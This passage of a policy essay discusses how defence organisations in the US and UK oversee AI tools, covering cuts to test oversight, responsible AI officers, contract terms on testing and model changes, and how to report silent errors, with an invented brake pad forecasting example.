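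GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but left the office less able to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. Staff told the auditors that they had been given more programmes, or ones outside their expertise, and that the services were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. Losing colleagues to the cuts may have influenced their views, but they also know the work first-hand. Most back-office tools would not have reached this office even before the cuts, so a supply branch that wants an independent tester has to find one elsewhere.

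### Britain's senior officers

Britain has put a named person in charge of AI policy in each part of defence. Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, have a responsible AI senior officer. Each officer submits an annual statement, backed by auditable evidence, on whether their organisation follows the Ministry of Defence's AI policies.

*Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the UK Ministry of Defence's first summary of these statements, explains that the officers ensure suitable processes exist, while local managers handle most risks. The officers do not build, test or certify systems and are not responsible for assuring individual ones. In the invented case, a senior officer would answer for whether the depot had a way to monitor its forecast, and the head of supply would still answer for the forecast itself.

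Over half of the organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. All the statements listed a shortage of qualified people as the biggest challenge. Organisations also said they urgently needed more consistent contract terms. The ministry deserves credit for publishing these problems.

A minority of organisations reported that they were not yet using AI, though that answer depends on how thoroughly they looked.

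The ministry concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but it gives no figures for either. It does not report how many systems the organisations have, how many have passed a test, or how many errors or incidents staff found. A reader therefore can't tell an organisation with reliable systems from one that has not checked its systems. Next year's statements could fill much of this gap by reporting the number of systems at each risk rating, the share tested in the past year and the error rates in random samples.

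### What a contract has to secure

The head of supply can't answer for the brake pad forecast if the supplier may change the model without notice. Buyers need to secure rights such as notice of model changes before they sign. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) describes two civilian cases from the Federal Emergency Management Agency in which buyers lacked rights they needed. One team used an existing contract because a new one would have taken too long, and then could not require the vendor to test its planning tool after the award. Another team had not obtained certain data rights, so it could not share its model's damage assessments with state partners.

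For silent errors, four terms matter most. The time limits in the table are suggestions.

| Term | What the supplier agrees to do |
|---|---|
| Access to data and logs | Keep the input, output and model version for every record, and hand them over in a usable format on request and when the contract ends |
| Notice of model changes | Describe each change 30 days in advance and keep the old version available, with same-day notice for urgent security fixes |
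| Right to test | Let the buyer or an independent tester try every version on data the supplier has not seen |
| Duty to report errors | Tell every affected customer within five working days of confirming a fault that produces wrong outputs without an alarm |

US guidance supports much of this but leaves gaps. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis took two imaginary programmes, an AI targeting system and a conventional flight planner, through the planning stage of the Pentagon's process for buying software. They judged whether the rules gave a programme team clear instructions in five areas. For the AI system, the instructions were clear on testing but only partial on data, traceability, upkeep and human oversight. The rules did not clearly require the team to record which data, model and software went into each release, or define how much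 drift should lead to retraining. They were generally adequate for the flight planner.

One researcher made all the judgements, and Lugo and Davis note that the findings may apply less to simpler office tools such as GenAI.mil. The gaps probably still matter for a parts forecast trained on a depot's own records, because it too depends on data and can drift. Lugo and Davis point to M-25-22, a White House memo on buying AI, as a useful source of terms. The memo supports continued testing after the award, test data that the agency controls, and performance standards that a new version must meet before release.

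Di Cooke makes similar proposals for Britain in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Ministry of Defence's standard contract conditions were written for patents, designs and technical documents, not for training data or a model's learned parameters. Cooke wants suppliers to deposit the data and parameters with a neutral third party, so the ministry can recover them if a supplier fails or refuses access. Contracts would also include a protected budget for monitoring, because unfunded monitoring tends to depend on goodwill.

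Under Cooke's plan, routine updates would get quicker approval than major changes. This is sensible in principle, but a supplier would probably call the brake pad update routine, since it changed only how the model handled blanks. Every update should therefore go through the buyer's fixed test set, however small the supplier considers it. Cooke would also have the responsible AI senior officers make routine retraining decisions. That goes beyond the strategic role the ministry describes, and a system owner who sees the forecasts every month is better placed to decide.

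The CSIS proposals do not include a duty for suppliers to report errors. This is a serious omission because a supplier hears from all its customers. If twelve depots use the brake pad forecast and one discovers the fault in May, the supplier could warn the other eleven before their shelves are empty. Suppliers may resist because they fear a report will be used against them in a claim for damages. A contract could provide that a prompt report is not an admission of fault and that hiding a known error is a breach.

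A single depot has little power to negotiate such terms with a large AI company, so the department has to secure them centrally. It could also learn from its earlier contracts. GAO found that the Defense Department and three civilian agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, such as which terms on testing and data rights had worked. All four agreed to start collecting them.

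### The dispute over speed

Officials who want faster approval have a reasonable case. Leaders at the Department of Veterans Affairs told GAO that contracts under the normal federal rules can take two years to award, by which time the technology is no longer new. In Britain, contracts worth more than £20 million used to take an average of 6.5 years, according to CSIS. In April 2026 the ministry opened a three-month route for software and AI. Clerks and old forecasting methods also keep making errors while a better tool waits for approval.

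Hegseth defended the cuts to the test office on similar grounds, writing that some of its functions were redundant and made it harder for the department to deploy the best systems quickly. He estimated savings of $300 million a year. GAO's auditors say the office can no longer oversee testing as deeply or broadly as before. In their AI report, they accept the aim of faster adoption but argue that people will adopt a system quickly only if they trust it.

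Neither side has measured the harm it warns about. The officials have not estimated how much slow approval has reduced readiness, and the auditors have not counted the errors that a full oversight staff would have caught.

Much of the delay comes from buying a system, not from checking its output. The Veterans Affairs leaders blamed market research and a contract approval process that can take up to a year. Cutting testers would shorten neither. Several useful checks also take place after release or while the contract is still under negotiation, so they need not delay anything:

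- The office names a system owner and a deputy.
- The software logs the model version for every record.
- Staff prepare 200 past cases with known answers during the negotiations and run them after every update.
- Staff compare 100 random records a week with ground truth, which takes five hours at three minutes each.
- Anyone who suspects an error can report it to one address.

As an invented example, suppose these checks take six hours a week and the tool saves 40. If the office waits 13 weeks for a full test, it forgoes 520 hours of savings. If it starts at once, the checks take 78 of those hours and it still saves 442.

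This trade-off is reasonable for office furniture or parts that arrive within days, but not for a promotion screen or a part that can ground an aircraft, because a weekly sample of 100 can take months to reveal a moderate rise in errors. Those higher-risk uses should wait for the full test. An office can therefore release the same tool quickly for some records and hold it back for others, which gives officials most of the speed they want while keeping the checks that matter most to auditors.

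### Reporting a silent error

Other depots would learn of the brake pad fault only if somebody reported it. The ministry's summary of the British statements mentions incident reporting once, as a task for working-level AI officers in military units, and gives no number of reports. CSIS would let operators' incident reports trigger a decision on retraining, but this helps only if operators file them. Somebody also has to read the reports as a set, as the central team that Snyder and colleagues proposed for the Air Force would do. Lugo and Davis want the department to review lessons at fixed points in each programme, because other research suggests that failures recur when organisations pass on lessons informally.

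A scheme that asks staff to report harm will miss most silent errors, since the harm comes later or to someone else. Staff should be able to report a wrong output even if it has not yet caused a problem. A report on the invented brake pad error might look like this:

| What to record | Brake pad example |
|---|---|
| Wrong output and correct answer | Forecast of 300 sets a month, when units needed 400 |
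| How staff know the correct answer | Storekeepers' issue slips from April to August |
| System, model version and records affected | Parts forecast, March version, five monthly orders |
| When the error began and when staff found it | April and September |
| Who relied on it | The depot's planner and a division preparing an exercise |
| How somebody noticed | A mechanic asked for pads and the shelf was empty |
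| Checks that it passed | The supplier's tests and the planner's approval |
| Who else may have the same error | Eleven other depots that use the model |
| What staff have done | Restored the old version, ordered more pads and told the division |

The lines on passed checks and other users are the most valuable, because they show which check needs repair and whom the central team should warn. An ordinary fault ticket is designed to record what has stopped working, so it has no obvious place for either. The form should take only a few minutes, with the system owner filling in whatever the mechanic can't know. Reports of personnel errors need restricted access, because the details could identify the officer concerned.

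The number of error reports depends on how many errors staff notice as well as how many the system makes. Suppose a random sample implies that an office has about 100 wrong records a month, but its staff report five. Then about 95% of the errors go unreported. If reports rise to 20 the next month while the sample shows no change, the staff have become better at noticing errors and the system is no worse. A manager who saw only the reports might wrongly conclude that the system was failing and discourage staff from reporting errors.
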